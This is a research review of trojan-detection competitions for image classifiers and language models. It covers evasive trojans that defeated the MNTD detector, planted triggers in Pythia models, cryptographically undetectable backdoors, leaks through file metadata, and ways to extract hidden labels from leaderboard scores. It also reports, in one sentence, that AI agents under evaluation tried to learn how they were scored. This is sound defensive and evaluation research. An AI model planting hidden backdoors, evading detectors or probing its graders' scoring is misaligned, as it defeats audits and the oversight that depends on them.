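Each entrant in the evasive-trojans track submitted 200 trojaned networks for reading handwritten digits, each with a trigger and target label that the organisers specified. Entrants received 200 clean networks for reference and could use any training method that met the required attack success rate.

A server then tested the entry with three detectors. One checked whether the networks had become less accurate on ordinary images, one was the specificity detector, and the third was MNTD. Only MNTD needed training. The server mixed the submitted networks with clean ones that the entrant had never seen, trained MNTD on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every network had been tested. MNTD therefore learned from labelled examples of the same trojans it had to find. The entry's score was the highest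 of the three AUCs, and lower scores were better.

Standard trojans scored 0.941 and the organisers' evasive baseline scored 0.739. The three best entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, reducing MNTD to chance. Mazeika and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had completely fooled MNTD when it could train on the attacker's own networks. They don't give the winning entries' training objectives, so it isn't clear what those entries did differently from the baseline.

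The scoring rule rewarded AUCs well below 0.5, even though reversing a detector's answers turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. Because the accuracy and specificity detectors were fixed in advance, entrants could exploit this flaw by submitting networks that a reversed detector would have caught. The winners still beat the baseline after the organisers took this into account.

### Near-perfect detection in 2022

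The table compares the winners with the organisers' best baseline. In the trigger-location track, the measure is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover together.

| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Target label | accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger location | overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
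| Evasive trojans | highest AUC (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Final round | AUC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

The baselines may have been weaker than their reputation. The organisers wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, and they had not yet checked either with the original developers when the main round ended (Mazeika, 2022, *Primary Round Concluded*). MNTD's score also dropped by 9 points when the organisers replaced a set of 1,000 validation networks, which they attributed to chance differences in the triggers and targets drawn. Still, neither problem could account for a gap between 0.737 and 0.9998.

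The Exness team won the detection track with simple regression models trained on summary statistics for each layer, similar to the features that later worked in TrojAI. These models worked well on three of the four image datasets, and the team also used trigger inversion. The IUB team, which tied for first place in the final round, fed the parameters directly into a deep network designed for time series. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier later also did well on the 2022 networks, once they had sorted the weights.

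Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they called good news for defenders. They may be right, but there is another possible explanation. Exness's features closely resemble those that, according to the notes on the companion paper, exposed trojans made without the randomisation term. If the detection track's networks also lacked that term, the winning detector may have been detecting the organisers' attempt at concealment. The extra training could also have contributed. Matched controls, trained further with the same losses but no trigger, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the competition paper doesn't describe any.

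In July 2022 an entrant reported a loophole in the validation networks. In response, Mazeika (2022), in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, banned features that were clearly loopholes, such as a stored count of training batches. The same announcement declared every feature derived from the trained parameters legitimate, which included the weight statistics. The ruling was fair to the teams, since they all had the same weights. But it also let them use any effect of unequal training that showed up in the parameters.

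The final round was a better test of whether the detectors generalised. The organisers had planned to create its networks using the method of Di Tang, the top entrant in the evasive-trojans track, but instead used that of the runner-up, a team called NJUST. Entrants got no new training networks and were expected to reuse their earlier detectors unchanged. On these networks, MNTD had an AUC of 0.498 and ABS 0.490, while IUB and Di Tang both reached 1.00.

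Their detectors must therefore have relied on something that NJUST's trojans shared with the earlier ones. It could be an effect of the trojans, but it could also come from training, since the organisers trained both sets of networks and NJUST's method may also have involved training clean networks further. The rules also made the test easier. In reply to Pavel Pleskov's forum question *Is training on validation set allowed?* (2022), the organisers let entrants look for clusters among the test networks and use them to improve their detectors. When half the networks are trojaned and any consistent difference separates them from the clean ones, an entrant only needs to work out which cluster is trojaned.

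The target-label track gives better evidence that the networks contained traces of the trojans themselves. Every network in it was trojaned and went through the same kind of training, so a general sign of longer training couldn't reveal a particular trojan's target class. The winning team, HRI, still identified the right class for 98.6% of the networks.

The trigger's location was much harder to find. Two equal-sized rectangles that share about 44% of their area would have an overlap score of 28.4%. Some shortfall is expected because planting one trigger can accidentally create others that also work, although the specificity loss was meant to prevent this. The target-label result doesn't show what the detection-track winners used, since a detector can get a perfect score by picking up signs of a model's extra training even when a genuine trace of the trojan is available.

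### A thousand trojans in one language model

In 2023 the organisers switched to language models. Entrants in the trojan track now had to find the triggers in models they knew were trojaned, rather than decide whether a model was trojaned. The organisers fine-tuned the 1.4-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, to contain 1,000 trojans each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Most of the triggers looked harmless. For example, a sentence about investing part of one's income in "magic leap" made the model write a command that tampers with a computer's shell.

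*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that entrants had a great deal of help. The organisers gave them the weights of the trojaned model and of the original, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. Entrants had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar's team won the track for the smaller model and came second on the larger one.

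The score was the average of two measures, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) set out in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The first, called REASR, is a version of the attack success rate for the entrant's own triggers. It measures how closely the model's output matches the target, whether or not the organisers had ever used the trigger. The second, recall, measures how close the entrant came to the triggers the organisers did use:

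recall = (1/|*Y*|) Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*)

For each true trigger *y* in one target's set *Y*, the formula takes the BLEU score of the entrant's closest guess *x*, then averages these scores over the true triggers. BLEU scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 by counting the short word sequences they share.

The winning entry in Maloyan and colleagues' comparison scored 0.987 on REASR and 0.167 on recall. It used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that starts with any string of tokens (words or pieces of words). GCG uses the gradient to find possible replacements for each token, tries a batch of them, and keeps the one that makes the target most likely. Straznickas and colleagues changed the search objective to give extra weight to whichever target token was currently least likely, because a model produces the complete target only if every token is right. They also tuned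 the settings, and cut the average search time from 120 seconds to 17.

But the strings they found were not the organisers' triggers. Straznickas and colleagues report that no team got more than 17% recall, while random inputs scored about 14–16% through chance matches. Training a model to respond to one phrase had also made it respond to many others. Prompt searches can also make models with no planted trojan produce chosen phrases, so in a real audit, finding a string that produces harmful text wouldn't prove that someone had planted a trigger.

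The search method was also poorly suited to finding the intended triggers. When the winners started GCG at a known trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about 33% of the time. Otherwise it moved to a nearby string that produced the target more reliably, so a search that reached an intended trigger would usually have left it. In the practice phase, GCG had stayed at the known trigger only 5.5% of the time. The organisers then added training to stop standard searches from finding triggers easily, and the winners thought this had made the final models harder to attack.

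### Clues from the published triggers

The 200 published triggers showed entrants roughly how the hidden ones were written. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that randomly sampled sentences in a similar style would score 14–17% recall, because some of their word sequences would match the hidden triggers by chance. The best search methods did no better. An entrant could therefore have equalled the top recall score by imitating the organisers' writing, without examining the model or learning what the triggers were.

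Anshuman Suri, in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, describes trying to use another regularity in the published examples. The pairs had extremely low perplexity, meaning that the model assigned them very high probability. He therefore let his search continue after it had found working triggers, and submitted the 20 candidates with the lowest perplexity for each target. His recall rose from about 13% to 16%, which is still within the range of random guessing.

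The published triggers were far more useful for producing the targets. Suri and the winners both found that searching for a trigger for one target went much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Suri suspected that the organisers' method of inserting the trojans had pushed them close together inside the model. If so, entrants benefited from a clue left by the insertion process that an auditor looking for a single trojan could not use, because the auditor would have no other triggers to start from.

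*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a more direct way to recover triggers. It reports that language models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them. Simple prompting can often make such a model reproduce a complete example, including the trigger and the target output. This recovers the intended trigger rather than another string that happens to work, but it depends on memorisation, so the same trojan planted with less memorisation would be harder to detect this way.

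### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient detector will find, provided certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. A detector is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

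Their simplest construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The attacker adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such signatures. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the original, so these testers can't detect the backdoor if secure signature schemes exist. Someone who reads the model's code or weights might still notice the routine.

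A second construction hides the backdoor even from testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to models built from random Fourier features, a simple kind of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret structure, then trains the rest of the model honestly. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The researchers also give a similar construction for small random networks, based on the assumed hardness of a different statistical problem.

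In the second construction, the clean and backdoored models go through the same training, and only the random numbers differ. An efficient detector has neither a behaviour clue nor a production clue. A large set of labelled examples wouldn't help, because anyone who knows the attack can already generate as many as they like, and the proof accounts for this.

The contest organisers planted their trojans in ordinary networks by fine-tuning, with no cryptographic protection, so the perfect scores of 2022 don't conflict with the theorem. The scores do show that this way of planting trojans left a trace. Maloyan and colleagues point out that the undetectable backdoors exist only for toy models so far, though it may be possible to extend them to the transformers behind modern language models. They suggest that contest trojans may be detectable partly because the organisers made the problem easier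 than it could have been. A detector that wins such a contest may work on other trojans planted in a similar way, but its score doesn't measure how well it would do against an attacker who hides the backdoor better.

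## What the TrojAI post-mortem shows about the clues detectors used

TrojAI's test teams later studied when the submitted detectors worked and when they failed, and Reese and colleagues report the results. Several of these studies are relevant to the distinction between behaviour clues and production clues, though the teams didn't set out to separate the two.

### Running detectors on other rounds' networks

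A detector that has learned what trojans have in common should also work on networks from another round. The organisers tested this with rounds 2, 3 and 4, which used image-classification networks and ran from August 2020 to February 2021.

Detectors mostly did badly on networks from later rounds. The strongest entries in round 2 came from SRI International and from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, the group behind ODSCAN. SRI's entries generalised slightly to rounds 3 and 4, while those from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers generalised slightly to round 3 and poorly to round 4. Arm and the University of California San Diego did well in round 3, but their detectors generalised poorly to rounds 2 and 4. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers also did well in round 3, but none of its entries generalised well to round 4.

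That team had more success with earlier rounds. Some of its round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3, while SRI's round 4 detectors didn't carry over to either. Reese and colleagues consider the team's progress a success for the programme. But by then teams had seen labelled networks from the earlier rounds and could have trained on them, so good results on those rounds are weaker evidence of a general method than good results on new rounds would be.

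The comparison also used cross-entropy, which can be poor even when a detector ranks the networks well, as happened with the linear classifier in round 16. Suppose a detector gives every trojaned network in a new round a probability of 0.99 and every clean one 0.90. Its AUC is 1.0, but its cross-entropy is 1.16, worse than guessing. Some of the detectors that seemed not to transfer may only have needed a new threshold.

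Even when a detector truly fails to transfer to a new round, the cause could be new triggers or new training settings, since a round could change both. Success would also have been ambiguous, because the same organisers produced all three rounds. The test teams later tried to run older detectors on round 11, but after a software update the detectors could not load the newer networks.

### Which networks the detectors got wrong

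A second study looked for patterns in the detectors' mistakes. The organisers had recorded dozens of facts about each network, such as its learning rate, number of classes and trigger size. For each good detector, analysts at NIST trained a decision tree to predict from these facts whether the detector would classify a network correctly. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the network trained for fewer than four epochs.

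They then ranked the facts by their Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the facts used to make it. Suppose the predicted accuracy is 80% for an average network, 90% for one with few epochs, 84% for one with a high learning rate, and 92% for one with both. Adding the epoch count raises the prediction by 10 points if it comes first and by 8 if it comes after the learning rate, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 9 points. The learning rate gets the remaining 3 points of the 12-point increase.

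In round 10, the object-detection round of August 2022, the number of training epochs was the strongest predictor of detector accuracy. The 70 selected detectors were correct about 94% of the time on networks trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% of the time on the rest. The learning rate ranked second, with 85% accuracy on networks trained at rates above 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 68% on the rest.

The margins of error for the epoch figures are only about one point, but they appear to have been calculated as if roughly 10,000 verdicts were independent, when all the detectors were tested on the same 144 networks. If the detectors had all made the same mistakes, the margins would be about 6 points for the short-trained networks and 10 for the others, and the gap of nearly 20 points would still be clear. The low-learning-rate group contains only about 16 networks, though, so its margin could be as high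 as 23 points, and the learning rate may have had no effect.

Even if the gap is real, the detectors may not have used epochs as their clue. If they had treated long training as a sign of a trojan, they would have wrongly flagged clean networks with many epochs and missed trojaned networks with few. If long training had instead blurred a genuine trace of the trojan, the detectors would mainly have missed trojaned networks with many epochs. The figures combine clean and trojaned networks, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The trojan may also affect the number of epochs. TrojAI used early stopping, which ends training once a network stops improving, and a trojan that is hard to learn could delay that point.

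The effect of epochs also reversed between rounds. The table shows the detectors' accuracy above and below the cut-off the analysts reported.

| Round | Task | Cut-off | Accuracy with fewer epochs | Accuracy at or above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | sentiment of reviews | 94 | 89% | 81% |
| 9 | language tasks | 26 | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | object detection | 4 | 94% | 75% |
| 13 | object detection | 51 | 82% | 76% |
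| 22 | Windows malware | 5 | 54% | 58% |

Some of these differences mean little. The 97% in round 9 comes from about three networks. In round 22, the detectors correctly classified 83% of the trojaned networks but only 28% of the clean ones, so they flagged most networks regardless of training. In round 7, the number of epochs made no noticeable difference. The results rule out a simple rule, such as "longer training means trojaned", that worked in every round, but each round could still have had its own clue in how the networks were produced.

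In round 13, the semantic label was the only property of the trigger that affected whether the detectors succeeded. Their accuracy depended more on how well the network performed its task. The detectors were right 72% of the time on networks that scored high on triggered test images, and 91% of the time on the rest.

A detector that found every kind of trigger equally well would be insensitive to the trigger's properties, so this insensitivity doesn't show that the round 13 detectors were ignoring the trojans. Most of the detectors in this analysis came from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose ODSCAN searches for triggers directly. The weaker detectors did depend on details of the trigger. ICSI's, for instance, had particular trouble with grey polygons.

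Trigger type mattered much more in other rounds. In round 11, where the organisers took particular care to balance the settings, accuracy on trojaned networks dropped by more than 20 points when none of the triggers was a photo filter applied to the whole image. A higher learning rate lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. In round 7, where the networks picked out names in text, the detectors correctly classified 47% of the networks with one kind of word trigger and 90% of the others. If a detector only recognised extra training, its accuracy should not have depended so much on the type of trigger, unless some triggers also changed how the training went.

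Reese and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cover very little of the range of possible settings. In round 4, they had around 300 networks, while the settings they studied allowed about 900 million combinations. Some conditions in that round, such as the amount of simulated rain and fog, were not balanced. The analysts also discarded 68 of round 10's 108 recorded settings as irrelevant or closely correlated with others, so a setting they kept may stand in for one they dropped.

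The trees may be less reliable than they look. They usually matched the detectors' results with F1 scores of 95% or more (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect), but the analysts set no limit on the size of the trees and calculated the scores on the input data, which would reward a tree for memorising individual networks. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) provides better evidence that training settings can affect detection. It reports a controlled experiment in which changing the number of epochs, learning rate and poisoning rate cut one detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%.

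### Rounds left out of the analysis

The analysts excluded rounds with known errors, rounds that teams had solved too quickly, and rounds with too few networks or no good detectors. The language-model round of April 2024 had only 12 networks for 16 recorded settings. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following language models, no detector reached an AUC of 0.6. The analysts also drew no conclusions from round 16, on reinforcement learning, because their trees matched the detectors with an F1 score of only 53%.

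The analysis excludes the rounds that were solved quickly, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what makes detection hard. But a strong shortcut would also make a round quick to solve, so these are the rounds in which leakage would have been easiest to find.

Teams solved round 5 immediately, and some of its ground truth was wrong. According to NIST's data page for the round, *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, a packaging error left triggers in some supposedly clean networks. The page lists 47 of them among the 504 test networks, and NIST recommends using round 6 instead. Round 1 had a smaller error of the opposite kind. NIST notified participants that a software bug had produced four networks labelled "poisoned" that had no trigger.

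Errors like these penalise a detector that really finds trojans, because its correct answers don't match the wrong labels. They can also help reveal a shortcut. If a detector consistently classifies networks as clean when they contain working trojans but were mislabelled as clean, it is probably using something other than the trojan.

### Trojans that mostly fail

The organisers normally released a trojaned network only if its trojan worked reliably. They had also trained many networks that didn't meet this standard, and tested whether detectors could recognise them anyway.

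In round 15, the question-answering round of August 2023, the organisers measured attack success by how closely a network's answers to triggered questions matched the answers the trojan was meant to produce. A network had to score above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be accepted. Most of the rejected networks scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, but they still answered ordinary questions well. The organisers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the rejected networks and the clean networks from the original test set, and the median detector lost less than 0.05 AUC.

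Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to trojans with high success rates. One possible reason is that training in a less successful trojan still changes the network's response to the trigger, though not enough to produce the intended answer every time. A detector that picks up this partial change is working correctly, and an auditor would want to know about the change.

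Alternatively, the detectors may have been picking up traces of the training meant to plant the trojan. Those traces could remain even if the trojan hardly worked, in which case the detectors would be detecting the attempt to plant a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

The AUCs could also have stayed high because the clean and weakly trojaned networks differed in quality. The clean networks had passed the organisers' quality checks, while the weakly trojaned ones were rejects, and somewhat more of them did poorly on ordinary questions. *Leftovers*, a public collection of unreleased TrojAI networks in the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* series, comes with a warning that its networks may be poorly trained. A fairer test would use matched controls, trained with extra examples that taught a harmless rule.

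Separating the detectors by method would also help, because one that searches for a working trigger should have more trouble when the trigger seldom works, while one that classifies the weights might not. The median for all submissions doesn't show whether the two kinds differed in this way.

The results were different in the language-model round of April 2024. A trojan had to work on more than 95% of triggered inputs, and the model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From 40 models that kept their general ability, the organisers selected the 12 in which every trigger fell short of the 95% standard, and ran each team's best detector on them. The four leading detectors had perfect AUCs on the official test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

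A large drop doesn't necessarily mean a detector is bad, since one that relies on the trojan's behaviour would be expected to show it. With so few models, though, one or two difficult cases could have lowered a score considerably. The official round was just as small, which makes the perfect scores less impressive too. Neither result shows what the detectors were using, but the small drop in the question-answering round gives more reason to suspect a production clue.

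### How the placement of the target text affects probes

The organisers also looked inside the language models from the April 2024 round, using linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. In this case, it was meant to tell whether an input had activated the trojan. The researchers averaged the activations for inputs that did so, averaged them for inputs that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

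*d* = μ(active) − μ(inactive)

The probe's score for a new input with activations *h* is *d* · *h*, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A high score means the activations resemble those of an active trojan. The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer, using the activations at the last token of the input.

The triggered inputs all ended with the trigger, so a probe could identify them by the trigger's last word without learning anything about the trojan. To test for this shortcut, the researchers made a second set of clean inputs that ended with the same word but did not contain the full trigger. Before the first layer, probes did well with ordinary clean inputs but no better than chance with the new ones, which shows that the early success had come from the word itself. After about four layers, the probes did equally well with either set, so by then the model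 had evidently combined the words of the trigger into a more specific signal.

The researchers examined the trojans in 40 models and took the best layer's AUC for each trojan. The mean AUC was 0.998 for models trained to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for models trained to produce it anywhere after the trigger. No other training setting had nearly as strong an effect, and the learning rate, number of epochs and share of poisoned data made little difference.

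A likely explanation is that a model about to produce the target text has to represent it in its activations at the end of the trigger, which is where the probe reads them. If the target can come later, the model doesn't need to represent it yet. The near-perfect figure therefore depends on how the organisers arranged their training examples and isn't a general property of trojans. But that arrangement also changes when the model produces its target, so the figure isn't just an artifact of how the models were made.

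Placement also distorted the apparent link between attack success rate and the probe's AUC. Their correlation was 0.82 across all the trojans, but 0.48 among those with immediate targets and −0.20 among those with random placement. Much of the overall correlation must have come from the difference between the two groups.

These probes couldn't replace a detector in an audit. The researchers needed examples with the trigger to train them, so they already had to know what the trigger was. They also reported results from the layer that scored best on the test data, which slightly favours the probes.

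A similar control changed the conclusion of a test with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The trigger was the word "playfully". In several layers of the trojaned model, texts with the trigger shared fewer active features with ordinary texts than they did in a clean model, as one would expect if the trigger activated a special feature. But harmless texts, including texts with "talkative", a word that had no role in the trojan, also shared fewer active features with each other in the trojaned model, so the researchers could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the trojan.

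### Clean networks that look trojaned

Detectors also flagged some clean networks, and different teams' detectors often flagged the same ones. This could happen because ordinary training gave those networks weaknesses that work like trojans. For example, if a network's training photographs of cows always have grass in the background, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that association. Some researchers call such weaknesses natural trojans, but the organisers came to prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them.

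The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for candidates in the first 12 numbered rounds. It selected the clean networks that at least half of the teams had misclassified with their best detectors. These made up 4–14% of the clean networks in most rounds, but rounds 2, 11 and 12 had only one or two each.

The researchers compared the candidates with thousands of random groups of clean networks from the same round. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. A separate search for causal links suggested that adversarial training was also related to how well detectors did on trojaned networks in rounds 4 and 6. The organisers had used it to help training converge and hadn't intended any connection with the trojans. But the evidence is inconsistent, since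 NIST's decision trees showed almost no effect of adversarial training in rounds 6, 10 and 11. A training detail like this can confuse detectors without giving away the answers, provided the organisers use it equally in clean and trojaned networks.

Round 5 had the most candidates, 36 of the 252 networks that the organisers counted as clean. But NIST found triggers in 47 supposedly clean test networks from that round. The 252 networks are exactly half the test set, which suggests that the researchers had not removed the mislabelled ones. Some of the supposed false alarms may therefore have been correct detections.

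To find out whether natural vulnerabilities had distorted the competition's scores, the researchers tried to build triggers for clean networks. For each traffic-sign network from round 11, they optimised patches of different sizes to make it misclassify an image. Small patches placed on the sign were the most relevant because they resembled many of the planted triggers. In trojaned networks, this search sometimes rediscovered the trojan. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time and attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

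After the researchers set aside the patches that had recovered a planted trigger, the success rates in clean and trojaned networks looked similar. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that the networks had natural weaknesses, but that these were different enough from the trojans not to affect the scores. This may be true of round 11, but only one of its 108 clean networks was mistaken for a trojaned one by at least half of the teams, so the result gives little information about the rounds in which such false alarms were common.

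## Clues outside the network: file details and leaderboard scores

Auditors receive each network as a set of files, and a contest returns a score for each attempt at classifying the networks. Both the files and the scores can give away the answer without anyone examining what the network computes. Among the contests described so far, there is one documented leak through the files, in the 2022 NeurIPS challenge. TrojAI has labelling errors and an odd pattern in the file numbers, but apparently no confirmed leak.

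### The 2022 loophole

On 20 July 2022, the day after the Trojan Detection Challenge opened its validation leaderboard, Mazeika announced that an entrant had found a loophole in the validation networks. Mazeika didn't specify the loophole in the announcement, but a new rule banned features such as the stored count of training batches and a difference in Python classes.

The count comes from batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's activations using averages over each batch of training examples. In PyTorch, the software library the contests used, such a layer counts the batches it has processed and saves the total with the weights. Suppose a clean network trains for 10 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 128. Each epoch has 391 batches, so the counter ends at 3,910. If the organisers then train a copy for 5 more epochs to plant a trojan, the copy's counter ends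 at 5,865, and an entrant could separate the clean networks from the trojaned ones perfectly using the counter alone.

The counter is a clue only to how the network was produced. Setting it to zero would normally leave every prediction unchanged, and planting the same trojan in fewer steps would produce a different count. The clue would also have worked on only some of the networks, because Mazeika and colleagues trained vision transformers on traffic signs, and these normally have no batch normalisation.

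When PyTorch saves a whole network, the file records the name and location of the Python class (the piece of code) that defines it. This record could reveal whether any given network was trojaned if one script produced the clean networks and another the trojaned ones, and each script had its own copy of that code.

The organisers replaced only the validation set, so the labelled training networks presumably didn't have the discrepancy. An entrant would have seen two kinds of file without knowing which was trojaned. They could have found out with a single leaderboard submission, since labelling one kind as trojaned would give an AUC of 1.0 if the guess was right or 0.0 if it was wrong.

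The organisers released the new networks on 25 July and deleted all the scores from the old ones. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) dataset record now marks the original release as deprecated because of the loophole. MNTD scored 9 points lower on the new set, which the organisers attribute to chance differences in the triggers. That is more plausible than the loss of the loophole, because MNTD uses only a network's outputs and so couldn't have used a counter or a class name.

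### Other clues in the files

Many other file details could separate clean from trojaned models. The ones below are possibilities, not reported leaks.

| Detail | How it could reveal the answer |
|---|---|
| File names and order | The organisers number all the clean models before the trojaned ones. |
| Timestamps | They make the trojaned models in a later batch. |
| File size | One script saves extra data, such as the state of the training program. |
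| Saved training settings | A settings file names the poisoned dataset or lists more epochs. |
| Example inputs | The samples supplied with a model include one that contains the trigger. |
| Vocabulary file | The trigger is a new token, so it appears in the model's word list. |
| Adapter files | The settings of a LoRA adapter include the name of the training run. |
| Repository history | An earlier version of a model's public description says what was planted. |

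Some of these clues would be fair evidence in a real audit. If a supplier says it finished a model in March and the weights date from June, the auditor should ask what happened in between. A new token in the vocabulary may even be a clue to the behaviour itself, if the trojan can't work without it. Published training data can describe the planted behaviour in words, as the synthetic documents used to train Anthropic's hidden-objective model do.

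TrojAI's releases can include a lot of information besides the model itself. In NIST's *Round 0 (Dry Run)*, the folder for each of the 200 networks held example images, the ground truth and the model. By round 5, NIST listed up to 15 items per network, including a training log, statistics for every epoch and the name of the computer that trained it. Several of these items, such as a folder of 20 example texts with the trigger inserted, exist only for trojaned networks.

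This did no harm in the training set, where entrants already had the labels. NIST kept the test networks sealed on its own server until the round closed, and its file list describes the released archive, not what a detector could see during the contest. The risk is greater for researchers who now use the released test sets as a benchmark. A program that reads the whole folder could get a perfect score by checking whether it contains triggered examples.

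### Errors in the labels, and a pattern in the numbering

Round 5's packaging error left triggers in supposedly clean networks. Besides the 47 test networks mentioned earlier, NIST's list includes 158 of the 1,656 training networks and 38 networks in the holdout set, which the organisers kept back. Round 1's error affected only four networks, two in the training set and two in the test set, which were labelled as poisoned but had no trigger.

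Wrong labels limit the score a detector can get without using a shortcut. Suppose a detector finds every working trojan in round 5's test set and gives them all the same high score. It ranks the 252 networks labelled as trojaned above 205 of the 252 labelled as clean, and ties them with the 47 that are mislabelled. Its AUC against the faulty labels is (205 + 47/2)/252, or about 0.91. A score well above this on the same labels would suggest a shortcut.

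The list of faulty test networks also has a pattern that NIST doesn't mention on its page. The 504 test networks divide by number into seven runs of 72, and all 47 faulty ones are in the first half of a run (0–35, 72–107, 144–179 and so on). Random numbering would almost never produce this. The seven first halves together contain 252 networks, which is also the number of test networks that the organisers counted as clean.

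One explanation is that the clean and trojaned networks were numbered in alternating blocks of 36, so the number alone would reveal the label. But the packaging error may have affected only certain kinds of clean network, and those may have been numbered together for another reason. The faulty networks in the training and holdout sets don't follow the same pattern. Comparing the numbers with the ground truth in the released test set would show whether the blocks are real. Even if they are, a detector could have used them only if the server revealed each network's number or presented the networks in order.

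TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) says that the programme moved on from round 2 partly because of concerns about false positives in its networks, a data problem unrelated to files or labels.

### How a score can reveal hidden labels

A leaderboard score is calculated from the hidden labels, so each score contains some information about them. With cross-entropy, an entrant can choose predictions that make the labels easy to read off. Let *p* be the predicted probability that a network is trojaned and *a* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The loss on that network can then be written as

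−log(1 − *p*) − *y a*

where *y* is 1 if the network is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The entrant knows everything here except *y*. Adding up the losses gives a known total minus the values of *a* for the trojaned networks.

Suppose there are four networks and the entrant picks predictions for which *a* is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Every combination of labels then gives a different total, so the entrant can work out all four labels from one submission. If the sum of the losses is 1.1 below the known total, the trojaned networks must be the first, second and fourth, because 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 is the only way to make 1.1.

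The more precisely organisers report a score, the more labels it can reveal. After round 1 ended, TrojAI (2020) published cross-entropies for the holdout set to as many as 17 decimal places, which in principle is enough to encode the labels of about 50 networks. The scores came too late to help anyone competing in that round, but a live leaderboard with the same precision would have been easier to exploit.

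TrojAI's format made the trick harder, because teams submitted programs and never saw the hidden networks. A program would have had to recognise each network, perhaps by a checksum of its weights, to give the right prediction. The team might have learned those checksums from the relevant logs that, according to Reese and colleagues, the server sent back after each run, though nobody reports doing this. The organisers knew that feedback was a risk, and TrojAI's *Leaderboard Updates* says the aim was to give useful information about each run "without providing too much information".

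A team can also gain from repeated scores without trying to extract labels. Suppose it submits 50 versions of a detector that are all equally good, and chance moves each version's test AUC up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 50 scores will typically be about 0.045 above that detector's true AUC. TrojAI's limit of roughly one submission every twelve hours slowed this down but didn't prevent it. Later rounds also had a "dev" option, which ran detectors on the same hidden networks with fewer software checks, so its scores also gave teams information about the test set.

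In the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, entrants had the validation networks on their own computers and submitted only predictions. An entrant could have ranked one network above all the others and tied the rest. With 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, the AUC would have been 50.1% if the chosen network was trojaned and 49.9% if it was clean. At five submissions a day from 19 July to 17 October, this method would have revealed about 450 labels, and better-designed rankings could have revealed more.

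There is no report that anyone did this, and the validation scores didn't decide the prizes. But the extra labels could have increased the training data for the real test by almost half. If the organisers had made the clean and trojaned networks in different ways, more labelled examples would have made that difference easier to learn.

The test set was much better protected. Teams had five submissions in total, and Mazeika (2022) told entrants in *Test phase has started* that scores would stay hidden for at least the week of the test. Without scores, a team couldn't use one submission to improve the next. Under the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, anyone who created extra accounts to get around the limit risked disqualification.

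AI agents, as well as people, may look for information about how a contest is scored. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that AI agents under evaluation had tried to learn how they were scored. That is relevant to any auditing contest whose auditors are AI agents.

### Training, test and holdout scores in round 4

TrojAI's organisers checked whether teams had extracted information about the hidden networks through repeated submissions. They used round 4, which had 1,007 training networks, 288 test networks and 288 holdout networks. During the round, only the best detectors had run on the holdout set. Reese and colleagues report that the analysts later ran the submitted detectors on all three sets.

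A detector that had memorised its training examples would do much better on the training set than on the test and holdout sets. If a team had worked out test labels from its leaderboard scores, its detector would do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, because teams got no regular feedback on the holdout set.

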